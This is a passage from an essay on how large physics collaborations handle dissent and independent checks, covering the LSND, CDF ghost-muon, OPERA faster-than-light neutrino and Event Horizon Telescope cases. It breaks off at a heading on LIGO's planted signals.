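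Hill used the same detector and much the same methods as his colleagues, and he knew what they had found, so his paper was not strictly an independent analysis. But the disagreement lasted in the literature. The Particle Data Group's *Other neutrino mixing results*, part of the field's standard compilation of measurements, lists the two results side by side, with a note that Hill reached a contrary conclusion from the same experiment's data.

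### Thirty years of follow-up

LSND did get more years to take data. *Evidence for Neutrino Oscillations from the Observation of Electron Anti-neutrinos*, its final paper, covers data up to 1998 and upholds the claim, with an excess of 87.9 events and an uncertainty of about 23. The accelerator team had changed the target halfway through, and the data from before and after agreed. These results make it very unlikely that the nine events of 1995 were just a statistical fluctuation. They do less to answer Hill, who was worried about a systematic error, because any background leaking in through the gap under the tank would have continued for all six years.

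An outside reanalysis of LSND's data, *Muon-anti-neutrino ↔ electron-anti-neutrino mixing*, found that the evidence for oscillation came largely from the energies of the positrons. The evidence weakened as the analysts used less of the energy information, and the total number of events alone gave no significant sign of oscillation. Hill had also found that the conclusion depended on how one analyzed the data.

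Other teams looked for the same effect. KARMEN, a similar experiment 17.7 meters from its source, found 15 events where it expected 15.8, which ruled out much of the range that LSND favored. In 2007 MiniBooNE, an experiment at Fermilab, published its first result, and the University of Alabama, which had three physicists on the team, announced that simple oscillation could not explain LSND's finding. But by 2010 MiniBooNE's antineutrino data were consistent with LSND's, and in 2018, with more data, the team reported a significant excess of electron-like events.

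Physicists have since established that neutrinos do oscillate, but over much longer distances than LSND's 30 meters. To explain a change over so short a path, theorists proposed a fourth, "sterile" neutrino that does not interact directly with matter. MicroBooNE tested this idea in the same beam as MiniBooNE, using a liquid-argon detector that gives far more detailed images of each event. Electron neutrinos already in the beam might turn into sterile ones and hide the appearance of new electron neutrinos. The team therefore used two beams, with 0.57 and 4.6 percent electron neutrinos, because the gain and the loss could not cancel in both. *Search for Light Sterile Neutrinos With Two Neutrino Beams at MicroBooNE* (2025) reports that the data matched the predictions for the three known types and rules out, at 95 percent confidence, a single light sterile neutrino as the explanation for the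 LSND and MiniBooNE results.

This removes the leading interpretation of LSND's excess but does not explain what caused it. MicroBooNE observed different neutrinos in a different detector, so it could not check whether cosmic rays had entered a tank at Los Alamos in 1994. Hill's conclusion that the data contained no evidence of oscillation now looks better than his colleagues' claim, but his reason for it may still have been wrong. The extra events could have come from a background that neither side had thought of, and his smaller sample could have missed them by chance.

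### CDF's ghosts

CDF recorded collisions between protons and antiprotons. In 2008 a group led by Paolo Giromini was studying 743,006 collisions that each produced two muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. In nearly all such events from known sources, the muons start inside the beam pipe, within 1.5 centimeters of the beam. The group could select these events by requiring signals in the innermost layers of the detector. Measurements on well-understood particles indicated that 24.4 percent of the sample should pass, but only 143,743 events did, or 19.3 percent. Dividing 143,743 by 0.244 gives about 589,000 events that known sources could explain, which left about 154,000 unexplained.

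Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues (2008) called these events "ghosts" in *Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions at √s=1.96 TeV* because the events had gone unnoticed for so long. The ghosts also contained additional muons about four times as often as ordinary events did. They might have been a sign of unknown particles, or they might have come from pions and kaons, common particles that sometimes decay into muons in flight or get through the shielding and look like muons.

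CDF's internal review resembled the procedures at ATLAS and CMS. Each paper had "godparents", and the collaboration had to "bless" it before release. Physics World's *Fermilab 'ghosts' hint at new particles* (2008) reports that Giromini's group presented the draft to the collaboration in July, and that the review then forced the group to cut some of the wording about what the events might be. The paper released at the end of October claimed only that the events existed and that the team could not fully account for them. Dang expects this kind of minimal statement from groups that need agreement.

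Almost a third of about 600 members still left their names off, including some entire university groups. Many of them objected to the timing, which removing a sentence about new particles could not fix. Peter Renton of Oxford, whose group did not sign, told Physics World that other teams within CDF were studying ordinary explanations, and that his group wanted these studies finished before anyone drew conclusions about the events.

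The members who wanted to publish had reasons too. Giromini said his group had done every check it could think of. The ghosts also helped explain a long-standing puzzle, because some earlier measurements of bottom-quark production had come out too high, probably because physicists had counted ghosts by mistake. Others in the field could use that information whatever the ghosts were. Publication would also let outsiders look for the effect. Mark Lancaster of University College London described this as the spirit of the paper, although he had removed his own name from it.

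Within days, Giromini and six others released a separate paper proposing that three new particles had produced the ghosts. The review had kept this speculation out of the collaboration's paper, but it still became public. The review also left the public debate lopsided, because those most excited by the result had explained their reasoning in full, while the doubters had mostly just left their names off the collaboration's paper.

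### What the referees and later searches found

The paper did not appear in a journal until June 2010, when the European Physical Journal C published a shortened version. The editors and several referees still had doubts, so the journal printed an exchange alongside it, *Comments and Reply* (Bethke, Aaltonen and colleagues, 2010). The referees questioned whether the 24.4 percent figure applied to every ordinary source of muons. They pointed out that CDF could already explain about half of the ghosts and could not rule out that ordinary processes explained them all. They also argued that if the team could not model this background reliably, it should not be surprised by the background's odd properties.

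CDF replied that decays in flight might explain the number of ghost events, but not how far from the collision their muons started or how many extra muons came with them. It did not dispute that the ghost events most likely came from ordinary sources. The published paper, *Study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ interactions at √s=1.96 TeV* (Aaltonen, Adelman and colleagues), attributes about 69,000 of the 154,000 events to known sources and states that the uncertainty on this estimate may be large.

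D0, the Tevatron's other large experiment, had meanwhile looked for the effect. *Search for Excess Dimuon Production in the Radial Region* (2009) reports an excess of 712 events, or 0.4 percent of its sample, with uncertainties larger than the excess itself. Under a roughly similar selection, ghosts had made up about 12 percent of CDF's sample. Tommaso Dorigo, a CDF physicist who had signed the 2008 paper, considered this apparent refutation inconclusive. He explained on the website Science 2.0 that D0 had also failed to see the muons from pion and kaon decays that must have been there, so its software was probably poor at finding muons of this kind.

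CDF members kept working on the problem. Dorigo describes a simpler study on a larger sample, *An additional study of multi-muon events produced in pp̄ collisions* (Aaltonen, Álvarez González and colleagues, 2011). In events with additional muons, the two main muons flew apart in almost exactly opposite directions much more often than expected from known processes. A later paper, *Improved determination of the sample composition of dimuon events*, estimated the decays in flight to within 5 percent but still left some events unexplained. Dorigo suspected that other particles were getting through the shielding and passing for muons. Years later, he wrote on Science 2.0 that no independent analysis ever confirmed the signal, and that physicists came to treat it as a failure to understand CDF's muon detectors. The doubters were probably right that the ghosts had an ordinary cause, but nobody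 has shown what it was.

### What a missing name tells a reader

Some 200 of 600 names were missing, which showed other physicists that doubt within CDF was widespread, but not what the doubt was about. A signature seems to have meant that a member accepted the release of the paper, whatever he thought of the result. Dorigo signed although he thought the muons were fakes, while Lancaster took his name off even though he called the effect "very interesting and statistically significant". Readers could easily have mistaken the signers for believers in the ghosts and the others for disbelievers. Outsiders knew the non-signers' reasons only because a journalist asked some of them. The same was true in 2011, when some members of the OPERA experiment declined to sign its paper on faster-than-light neutrinos.

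A single missing name is even less informative. The LSND paper thanks Hill among the students who helped get the detector working and gives no hint that he disagreed. No author lists the University of Pennsylvania, where Hill was studying, as an affiliation.

Hill's paper, by contrast, gives his cuts, background estimates and where the discarded events lay. A physicist who doubted him could check whether his answer changed when the boundaries moved, and could compare his region with the collaboration's list of events. But the paper could not show how many colleagues shared his view. Only the press reported that two others had been worried enough to consider removing their names. To understand a dispute fully, readers need both the reasons for dissent and some idea of how many members hold them.

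### Who pays for dissent

An experimental particle physicist loses very little by taking their name off one paper. CDF's members had long publication lists, and those who withdrew with their whole university group did not stand out individually. In the earlier calculation's terms, *L*, the loss from a mistaken objection, was small, which is probably one reason so many withdrew.

Hill's dissent took much more effort and carried more risk. He had to carry out a full analysis, submit it to a leading journal and defend it against some 40 colleagues, some of whom a future employer might well ask for an opinion of him. The analysis was also part of the doctoral thesis he was about to defend. That must have raised the stakes, but it also helped him. A doctoral student is expected to produce work of his own, so he already had the data, the time and a reason to write the analysis up. He also thanks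 A. K. Mann for support and many discussions. The published accounts of the dispute do not follow his later career, so it is unclear how much his dissent harmed him in the end.

Few dissenters have these advantages. At CMS today, Hill would have needed the collaboration's approval to publish, and a technician or an engineer may have a well-founded doubt but no way to turn it into a paper. If a rival paper is the only way to explain dissent to outsiders, they will hear most objections without an explanation, or not at all.

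### Leverage or an easy way out

The right to withhold a name works best before publication. At LSND, three members talked about taking their names off the paper, and their concern reached people who could act on it. The collaboration did more analysis on the point that troubled them, and two of the three were satisfied. Hill's competing manuscript and the editors' refusal to choose must have added to the pressure from the threatened withdrawals.

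At CDF a far larger group withdrew their names, and the paper came out with the checks unfinished. Jacobo Konigsberg, one of the collaboration's two leaders, told Physics World that one should expect some people to feel uncomfortable signing such a paper. He evidently saw leaving names off as a reasonable way to accommodate disagreement. It allowed the doubters to avoid endorsing something they thought premature, but it also allowed the majority to publish without satisfying them first. If CDF had needed every member's signature, it would have had to finish the studies that Oxford wanted or give up on the paper.

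If every CDF member had held a veto, an outside check of the result would have come later or never. D0's leaders learned of the ghosts only when CDF released the paper, and they began planning a cross-check at once. Without the paper, other physicists would have gone on using bottom-quark measurements that the ghosts had distorted. Publishing over an objection is often reasonable when a wrong result would harm nobody. Overriding an objection is harder to justify when the decision cannot be reversed, as with a launch, because an outside check then comes too late.

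A collaboration can publish an objection with the result, instead of letting dissenters veto the paper or leaving them to withdraw their names silently. The European Physical Journal C published its referees' criticisms along with CDF's answers, which together took up about two pages. In 2008, CDF could have invited the members who did not sign to publish their objections in the same way. Other physicists would then have known from the start which background studies were unfinished, and CDF would have had to explain publicly why it was not waiting for those studies.

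## OPERA: the faster-than-light neutrino result

On 23 September 2011, a team at the Gran Sasso laboratory in central Italy announced that it had measured neutrinos traveling faster than light. Some senior members had asked for more checks first and, like the doubters at CDF, left their names off the paper. The following February, the team acknowledged that a badly connected optical fiber might explain the result, and in March 2012 its two leaders resigned.

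The OPERA team had about 160 members in 30 groups. They had built their detector to look for muon neutrinos that turned into tau neutrinos on the way from CERN. The speed measurement was a side project, and most members had no direct part in it.

### Timing neutrinos over 730 kilometers

The neutrinos traveled about 730 kilometers through rock, a distance the team knew to within 20 centimeters. Light would cover that distance in about 2.44 milliseconds. To compare the neutrinos with light, the physicists needed clocks at both ends that agreed to within a few nanoseconds. Light travels 30 centimeters in a nanosecond, which is a billionth of a second.

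Both laboratories got the time from the same GPS satellites and also had atomic clocks. GPS signals could not reach the Gran Sasso detector under its mountain, so equipment on the surface sent a pulse of light every thousandth of a second through 8.3 kilometers of optical fiber to an underground master clock, which set the time for the rest of the detector. The pulse took about 41,000 nanoseconds to arrive, and the team had to allow for this delay.

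The OPERA team could not measure each neutrino's travel time individually. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in bursts lasting 10,500 nanoseconds, and any proton in a burst might have produced the neutrino that OPERA detected. The physicists recorded the shape of every burst that led to a detection, added the shapes together, and looked for the time shift that best fitted the total to the arrival times of 16,111 neutrinos. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. This lead of about 18 meters implied that they had traveled faster than light by 25 parts in a million.

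The OPERA analysts worked blind, using old and incomplete values from 2006 for the distance and the delays until the end of the analysis. These values made the neutrinos look 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. The analysts then switched to updated values, which took off 987.8 nanoseconds and left 60.7. Blinding stops analysts from steering toward an answer they expect, but it doesn't catch an error in the updated values.

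### Six standard deviations

The result had a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds, because the number of neutrinos was limited, and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds, for possible faults in the equipment and the simulations. Together they come to √(6.9² + 7.4²), or about 10.1 nanoseconds. The 60.7-nanosecond result was therefore about six standard deviations from zero, and particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) gives the chance of a statistical fluke this large as one in a billion, and reports that most of the team considered the result solid enough to publish because of this figure.

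The calculation assumes that the team had thought of every important error and judged its size correctly. The systematic uncertainty combined 12 entries. The largest, 5 nanoseconds, was for the instrument that recorded the proton bursts, and the entry for the fiber at Gran Sasso was 1 nanosecond. The true error in the fiber delay was about 73 nanoseconds. The team had based the 1-nanosecond entry on how precisely it measured the delay in 2006 and 2007, when two methods agreed, and had assumed that the delay had not changed since.

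If the table had listed 73 nanoseconds instead of 1, the total uncertainty would have been about 74 nanoseconds, and the early arrival would have been 0.8 standard deviations, which is not unusual. Collecting more neutrinos would have made the result look more significant without correcting the error. With an unlimited number, the statistical uncertainty would have vanished and the apparent significance would have risen to 60.7/7.4, or about eight standard deviations.

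A high significance makes chance an unlikely explanation, but physicists must still decide whether the result is a discovery or an error missing from the table. If, to use invented numbers, one in 20 such delicate measurements contains a serious unnoticed error and the probability that neutrinos can travel faster than light is one in a million, then an error is 50,000 times as likely as a discovery, even with a statistical fluke ruled out.

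### How the fiber made the neutrinos look early

The end of the fiber was not fully screwed into the box that turned the light pulse into an electrical signal. In *OPERA*, a step-by-step account of the error, the physicist Strassler (2012) explains that less light than usual entered the box. The voltage inside therefore took longer to reach the 5 volts at which the master clock registered a pulse. The clock ran about 73 nanoseconds behind, so it recorded every neutrino as arriving too early.

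A second fault partly offset the first. The master clock ran fast by 124 nanoseconds per second between corrections, which made neutrinos appear to arrive late. It was corrected every 0.6 seconds, by which time the error had reached 74 nanoseconds. The error would have averaged 37 nanoseconds if neutrinos had arrived evenly through each cycle, but they tended to arrive in the early part, so the clock error canceled less of the fiber's effect.

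The final version of the paper by Adam and colleagues corrects both faults. It adds 72.6 nanoseconds to the fiber delay, which alone would change the neutrinos' arrival from 60.7 nanoseconds early to about 12 nanoseconds late. The clock correction and some smaller revisions move the arrival about 18 nanoseconds earlier. The neutrinos then arrive 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8. This is 0.6 standard deviations from the speed of light, so the corrected measurement no longer shows an anomaly.

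### The September vote

Nobody at OPERA knew of either fault in early September 2011, when the members argued over whether to publicize the result. The discussion became heated, according to Physics World, and they voted. Antonio Ereditato of the University of Bern, the team's spokesperson and leader, proposed releasing the paper online and presenting it at seminars before submitting it to a journal. A majority agreed, though several of the 30 group leaders opposed a release without further tests. Each researcher then decided whether to sign the paper, and about 10 senior members out of some 170 people declined.

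One of them was Caren Hagner, who led the University of Hamburg group. The physics blogger Bee (2011), in *FAZ*, translated parts of Hagner's interview with the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, in which she explained her reasons. Hagner said she had no reservations about the experiment itself but thought the announcement premature for so unusual an effect. She wanted a second group to analyze the data independently, as is normal in particle physics when a team believes it has found something new. She also wanted the statistical matching of protons and neutrinos redone with different techniques, and the arrival times measured with another part of the detector, the spectrometer. She expected these tests to delay publication by at least two months.

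The published result relied on plastic strips that give off light when a particle passes, whereas the spectrometer registers electric charge. According to Physics World, a timing analysis based on charge would require very precise and painstaking measurement of the cabling to isolate any errors in the timing system, including its electronics.

Several members of Hagner's Hamburg group did sign the paper, unlike the CDF groups that had withdrawn together. The Hamburg signers may have had more to lose by objecting than she did, or they may have agreed with the majority.

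Ereditato argued that the team had done everything it could and should now let others look for the mistake. He told Physics World in October that nobody outside had yet found a convincing fault, and that OPERA would continue its own checks while a journal considered the paper. Hagner disagreed. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she said, and she thought OPERA had to check those things itself before publishing. Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group and had signed, said the dissenters did not suspect anyone of hiding a mistake, but would feel more at ease with independent checks on a claim that threatened modern physics. By then the concern had spread, and an anonymous member said that up to half the collaboration opposed submitting the paper to a journal immediately.

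### Who found the fault

OPERA's own members found the fault in December. Strassler reconstructed the search from talks by two of them, G. Sirri and Maximiliano Sioli, both from Bologna. He does not credit any one person with finding it, and it is unclear whether the people who had refused to sign took part in the search.

During the autumn the team concentrated on the data analysis and on the effects of relativity. From 22 October to 6 November, CERN also supplied a beam with proton bursts 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its burst. The 20 neutrinos it selected again seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. The test addressed the worry about statistical matching, but it also made the false result look stronger. The same master clock had timed these neutrinos, and the same fiber was still badly connected.

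Between 6 and 8 December, the team remeasured the delay along the fiber for the first time since 2007. It had grown from about 41,000 to 41,075 nanoseconds. The team traced the increase to the connector and by 13 December had established that tightening it restored the old value. Strassler finds it puzzling that they had not made this check before the announcement. A reader of his blog suggested that the team had to wait for CERN's winter shutdown because work on the clock would have disturbed the main experiment. If so, the check Hagner wanted might also have had to wait until December, and the wait would have been closer to three months than two.

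To find out how long the fiber had been loose, the team used LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, about 160 meters away. Muons from cosmic rays sometimes pass almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross both detectors. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the times the two detectors recorded for 306 of these muons. The average difference was 668 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, and 595 nanoseconds before and after that period. OPERA's clock had therefore been off by 73 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 9, throughout the neutrino measurement. Hagner and Luca Stanco, the leader of the Padua group, had withheld their names in September but signed this paper.

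The muon data could have revealed the shift much earlier. According to the paper, 55 muons had crossed both detectors before the shift, and another 135 crossed them between the shift and the end of 2010. The two teams already had evidence of the shift in their data months before the announcement, but nobody had looked for it. The teams had originally compared their records to study large showers of cosmic rays.

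### How close the dissenters came

In March 2012 Stanco said that OPERA should have done more tests before submitting to a journal, including "the famous cable test". The technical papers suggest that in September the dissenters had come close to identifying the loose fiber but had not done so.

OPERA detected particles with a spectrometer and with plastic strips, and both relied on the same master clock. The formula that Agafonova and colleagues give for the time of an event includes the same fiber delay for both. If the physicists had compared the two sets of times, they would have agreed, and both would have shown neutrinos traveling faster than light. A second group analyzing the same recorded times would have got the same result.

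Only the cable measurement could have exposed the fault, and only if it covered the link from the surface to the master clock. It is unclear from the description in Physics World whether it would have. A test limited to the spectrometer's own cables and electronics, which come after the master clock, would have missed the problem, while one that covered the link would have included the measurement that revealed the fault in December.

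The dissenters were therefore right that the result was not ready, and one of their requests concerned the part of the experiment that had failed. Strassler (2012), in *Finally An OPERA Plot that Makes Some Sense*, considered them vindicated as soon as the suspected faults became public. But most physicists already expected some error, so the dissenters deserve credit mainly for asking OPERA to look for it before the announcement.

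### What outsiders could contribute

Hagner was right about the fiber. In the September paper, Adam and colleagues wrote that they had measured one of the delays at CERN three times in the previous two years. They also gave a value for the fiber at Gran Sasso, with an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond, but did not say when it was measured. A reader could not tell that the measurement was four years old, much less inspect the connector. Strassler makes the same point and suggests that outside questions may even have kept the team busy with the analysis when it should have been checking the hardware.

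Ereditato's argument is stronger for outsiders who had their own detectors. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, timed neutrinos from the special beam and reported in March 2012 that they traveled at the speed of light. LVD, also at Gran Sasso, supplied the records that dated the fault. These groups could show that OPERA's result was wrong, or when its clock had shifted, without knowing about the connector. The announcement may also have made it easier to get the special beam from CERN. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that after resigning, Ereditato continued to defend the decision to release an "uncomfortable" result for scrutiny and then search for the cause.

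What happened after December weakens his case. By the middle of that month, the team knew that the fiber could produce an error of about the right size, while other groups were spending time and money on plans to test the claim. The public learned of the problem on 22 February, when the journal Science cited unnamed sources familiar with the experiment, according to Physics Today's *Bad wiring could be behind superluminal neutrino result* (2012). OPERA acknowledged the two possible errors the same day. It had good reason to be careful, since the two faults would have shifted the result in opposite directions and it did not yet know how long either had lasted. But the September result had also been uncertain when OPERA announced it, so in Collins's terms the team went from an open culture to a closed one when it suspected a mistake.

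### Sixteen votes to thirteen

On 28 March 2012, OPERA members presented the analysis showing that the two faults explained the early arrivals. The next day the group leaders voted on whether they still had confidence in Ereditato and in Dario Autiero, the physics coordinator. Cold Facts' *Leaders of faster-than-light experiment step down* (2012), citing an anonymous member, reports that 16 voted against the pair and 13 for them, with several abstentions. The collaboration's rules required a two-thirds majority to remove a leader, which meant at least 20 votes even with abstentions excluded. Ereditato nevertheless resigned within minutes, and Autiero followed the next day.

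Autiero was criticized over the measurement and Ereditato over his management. Commissariat reports in *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns* that Stanco complained Ereditato had not made it clear enough to the media that the result was preliminary. Ereditato had urged caution when the result was announced. *Schnelle Teilchen überholen Licht*, a German-language news report from stol.it, quotes him as saying that the possible consequences for science were too great to draw conclusions yet. The result still made headlines around the world, as some of his colleagues had probably expected.

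OPERA thus needed two-thirds of the votes to dismiss a spokesperson, but announced its result with a majority that was not unanimous. A higher threshold would have made more sense for the announcement, because a collaboration can elect a new spokesperson in a few weeks but cannot undo the publicity around a claim that Einstein was wrong. Waiting would have taken only a few months.

### Voting on whether a result is ready

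A vote is a reasonable way to settle some disagreements about publishing. Members may have the same evidence but differ over how much embarrassment to risk or how long to keep other physicists waiting. A vote resolves such differences without giving every member a veto.

Even a unanimous vote would not have shown that the clock was right or that the fiber's connector was tight. Most of the voters had not worked on the timing, and those who had were relying on the same measurement from 2007. The votes therefore lacked the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires, so a large majority was hardly better evidence about the fiber than a single vote.

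Hagner and the others raised their concern before the announcement, they were senior enough to be listened to, and the people who heard them had the power to act. But the collaboration did not examine the concern in time. Members voted on whether to go public now or after more checks, and since Ereditato promised that the checks would continue, a member could think all of them worthwhile and still vote for release. The majority had turned a technical question, whether the timing system was still in the state the team had measured in 2007, into a decision about when to publish, and nobody had to answer the technical question first. If the rules had required a list of every delay in the timing system with the date of its last measurement, members would have seen before voting that the fiber's delay had last been measured four years earlier. The team took three days to remeasure it in December.

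## The Event Horizon Telescope and LIGO: separated teams and planted signals

At OPERA, Hagner wanted a second group to analyze the data before the announcement, but a majority could vote to go ahead without one. The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) and LIGO, two large astronomy collaborations, made comparable checks part of their normal procedure, so members didn't have to persuade their colleagues to do them. EHT members made the first pictures of a black hole in separate teams that could not discuss their work with one another. At LIGO, a few members secretly planted false signals in the data to test whether their colleagues would find them and judge them properly.

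### Four pictures from the same data

The EHT links radio telescopes around the world so that they work like one dish almost as wide as the Earth. It observed M87*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87, on four days in April 2017. Each pair of telescopes measures one component of the picture, and a very large number of pairs would determine it completely. The EHT had only eight telescopes at six sites, so most components were missing and many different pictures fitted the measurements. Analysts had to choose among them by assuming, for example, that the source is small or that its brightness changes smoothly.

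Such choices make it easy for researchers to find what they expect. The EHT's members knew that, in theory, a black hole should appear as a dark shadow inside a bright ring. In *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV*, the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2019) considered the risk of shared bias greater than usual, because nobody had imaged any source with such a network at this wavelength, or any black hole in such detail. The EHT also had no rival that could repeat the observation, whereas ATLAS can repeat a measurement by CMS.

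The collaboration therefore set up four imaging teams and kept them apart for seven weeks. The teams could not discuss their pictures with each other, or anything about the data that might affect the pictures, such as which telescope seemed unreliable. If they had shared doubts about the data, one respected member's distrust of a telescope could have led all four teams to discard the same measurements. Each team could process the data as it liked. Teams 1 and 2 concentrated on newer methods that adjust a whole picture until it fits the data and meets conditions such as smoothness. Teams 3 and 4 mostly used CLEAN, a method from the 1970s that builds up a picture from points of light.

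All four teams produced a ring that was brighter in the south and about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly how large an orange on the Moon would look from Earth. They disagreed about the ring's thickness and how the brightness varied around it. Team 1 also assumed more than twice as much total light from the source as any other team. If the teams had been talking, they might well have settled on a common figure early, and nobody would have seen how much the pictures depended on it.

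This arrangement made it easy for teams to disagree. A CMS member who doubts an analysis has to question colleagues in a meeting, but an EHT team that saw something other than a ring only had to submit its picture, which it was going to do anyway. No team had to decide whether its doubt was strong enough to mention. Within each team, however, members had to agree on one picture, so someone with doubts could still be overruled or keep quiet.

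The EHT repeated the procedure with five teams for Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) describes two changes. The participants already knew from the earlier work which data were troublesome, so the organizers could not keep that knowledge from influencing them. As the deadline approached, the teams were uncomfortable about submitting only one picture, so the organizers let each submit three, which let each team show how uncertain it was.

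### Testing the methods on invented sources

After comparing the four teams' pictures of M87*, the collaboration ended the teams' isolation and wrote three automated imaging programs to produce the published picture, instead of averaging the four. One program was based on CLEAN and two on the newer methods. The analysts tested them on synthetic data, which are simulated observations of a source whose true appearance is known, using four invented sources: a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. All four would have given measurements that resembled the real ones in several important respects, so a program that turned everything into a ring would have failed on the disk and the blobs.

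The analysts ran the three programs with 1,008, 37,500 and 10,800 combinations of settings. They kept a combination only if its pictures of M87* fitted the real data and its pictures of the invented sources were accurate to within about the telescope's resolution. Only 30, 1,572 and 529 combinations passed. For each program, the analysts then made a picture of M87* with the settings that had worked best on the invented sources. They blurred the three pictures to the same resolution and averaged them.

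They also checked whether the programs worked only on the four shapes used to tune them. They chose settings using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, then had the programs reconstruct the disk. All three programs produced a disk. This is arguably better evidence for the ring around M87* than the agreement of the four teams, because people who all expect a ring might all produce one.

The second stage still depended partly on the first, because the CLEAN program searched for light only within a circular area that the analysts set using the early pictures as a guide. The invented sources were also all compact, though the analysts argued that the data would have revealed any bright light farther out.

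### What the average leaves out

M87 has a jet that is prominent in pictures taken at longer wavelengths. The analysts added a simple jet to each invented source but could not recover it with any of the accepted settings, so the lack of a jet in the EHT's picture is not evidence that M87 had none. The collaboration attributed the problem to the telescope network, which had too few sites close together to record faint, extended light. More permissive rules for combining the pictures would not have fixed this.

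The averaging did affect finer details. The separate pictures show bright knots in the lower half of the ring, but the knots vary from one method to another, and the collaboration could neither confirm nor reject them. Galison and colleagues, some of whom have worked with the EHT, write that its overwhelming concern was to avoid announcing a ring that did not exist. They accept that this was reasonable for a first result, but say it may have led the collaboration to leave out real effects, such as light outside the ring. They recommend that future work also search for specific faint features that theory predicts, although physicists who search this way risk finding what they hope to see.

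A team looking for a dangerous flaw should weigh these errors differently. Leaving a faint streak out of the image because only one EHT team sees it does little harm, and someone can look again with a better telescope. But if only one of four safety teams finds a crack in a rocket, the other three probably missed it. Separate teams are useful in both cases, but keeping only the findings they all agree on would be a bad way to combine safety reports.

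### How much four groups can miss

A hypothetical example shows why real independence matters. Suppose four groups examine the same project, and each has a 30 percent chance of missing a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8 percent.

Now suppose that half the time the groups share one decisive assumption, so that they all miss the flaw or all find it. In those cases four groups do no better than one, and they miss the flaw 30 percent of the time. The overall chance of missing it is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.8, or about 15 percent, 19 times as high as before. Adding more groups would hardly help, because the shared assumption alone accounts for 15 percent. If the groups shared the assumption only a tenth of the time, the chance would fall to under 4 percent.

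Whether a flaw is caught also depends on how the project's managers use the groups' reports. If the groups are independent, managers who act on a report from any one group will catch a flaw more than 99 percent of the time, while managers who wait for all four groups to report it will catch it only 24 percent of the time. Acting on a single report will produce more false alarms, which someone will have to check.

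Like ATLAS and CMS, the EHT's four teams were not fully independent, because a fault in their shared data or initial calibration could have led them all to the same wrong picture. Galison and colleagues cite the logical point that agreement between methods guarantees a correct result only if at least one of the methods is already known to be right.

### Zollman's model and its critics

Galison and colleagues connect the isolated teams with modeling work that goes back to the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated a group of researchers who choose between an old treatment, whose effectiveness they know, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.

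In each round, the researchers use whichever treatment they currently think is better. They see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Using the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so if all the researchers give up on the new treatment, they will keep using the old one even if it is worse.

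Zollman gives an example with four researchers, who start out 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent confident that the new treatment is better. The last two try it. It is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16 percent of the time. When all four share their results, their confidence falls to 18, 30, 32 and 46 percent, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 percent confident, so she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

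In the simulations, Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a circle, where each researcher saw only the results of two neighbors. He made the new treatment the better one and ran each arrangement 10,000 times. The circle settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected group was much faster. A run of bad luck discouraged everyone in the fully connected group at once, but only a few people in the circle, so others there kept experimenting.

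*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of numbers. Zollman had given the old treatment a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent. With the new treatment's rate raised to 51 percent, and ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points. At 52.5 percent it disappeared. The advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the circle found the better treatment every time and the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20.

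Limiting communication therefore helped only when the problem was hard because the treatments were nearly equal, the group was small, or each round produced little data. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to restrict information when it is scarce, and suggest instead that some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or that the field require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone drops a theory. In a preprint of the paper, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) went further, calling reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract. The published paper also mentions two experiments with human subjects that found some evidence of an effect like Zollman's.

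The EHT's problem was hard in much the same way, with few teams and little data. But Zollman's model is about researchers who stop collecting evidence, and the EHT's teams already had all their data. A model from a later review, Zollman (2025) in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, fits them better. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and guessing aloud whether it contains more red or more blue. The fourth person draws two blue and one red but has heard three people say "red". The first of those guesses already implies at least two red marbles, enough to cancel out her own draw, so she sensibly says "red" too. Everyone after her does the same, and nobody learns that she drew mostly blue.

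In this example, the evidence does not emerge even though nobody is afraid or careless. The EHT avoided the problem by having every team record its answer before hearing any other team's. The teams were isolated for only seven weeks of the two years between observation and publication, far less time than the permanent separation in Zollman's circle. According to the review, no simple rule connects the structure of a network with the accuracy of its members' beliefs. A short period of separation followed by full discussion seems easier to justify than a general policy of telling colleagues less.

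### LIGO's hidden signals

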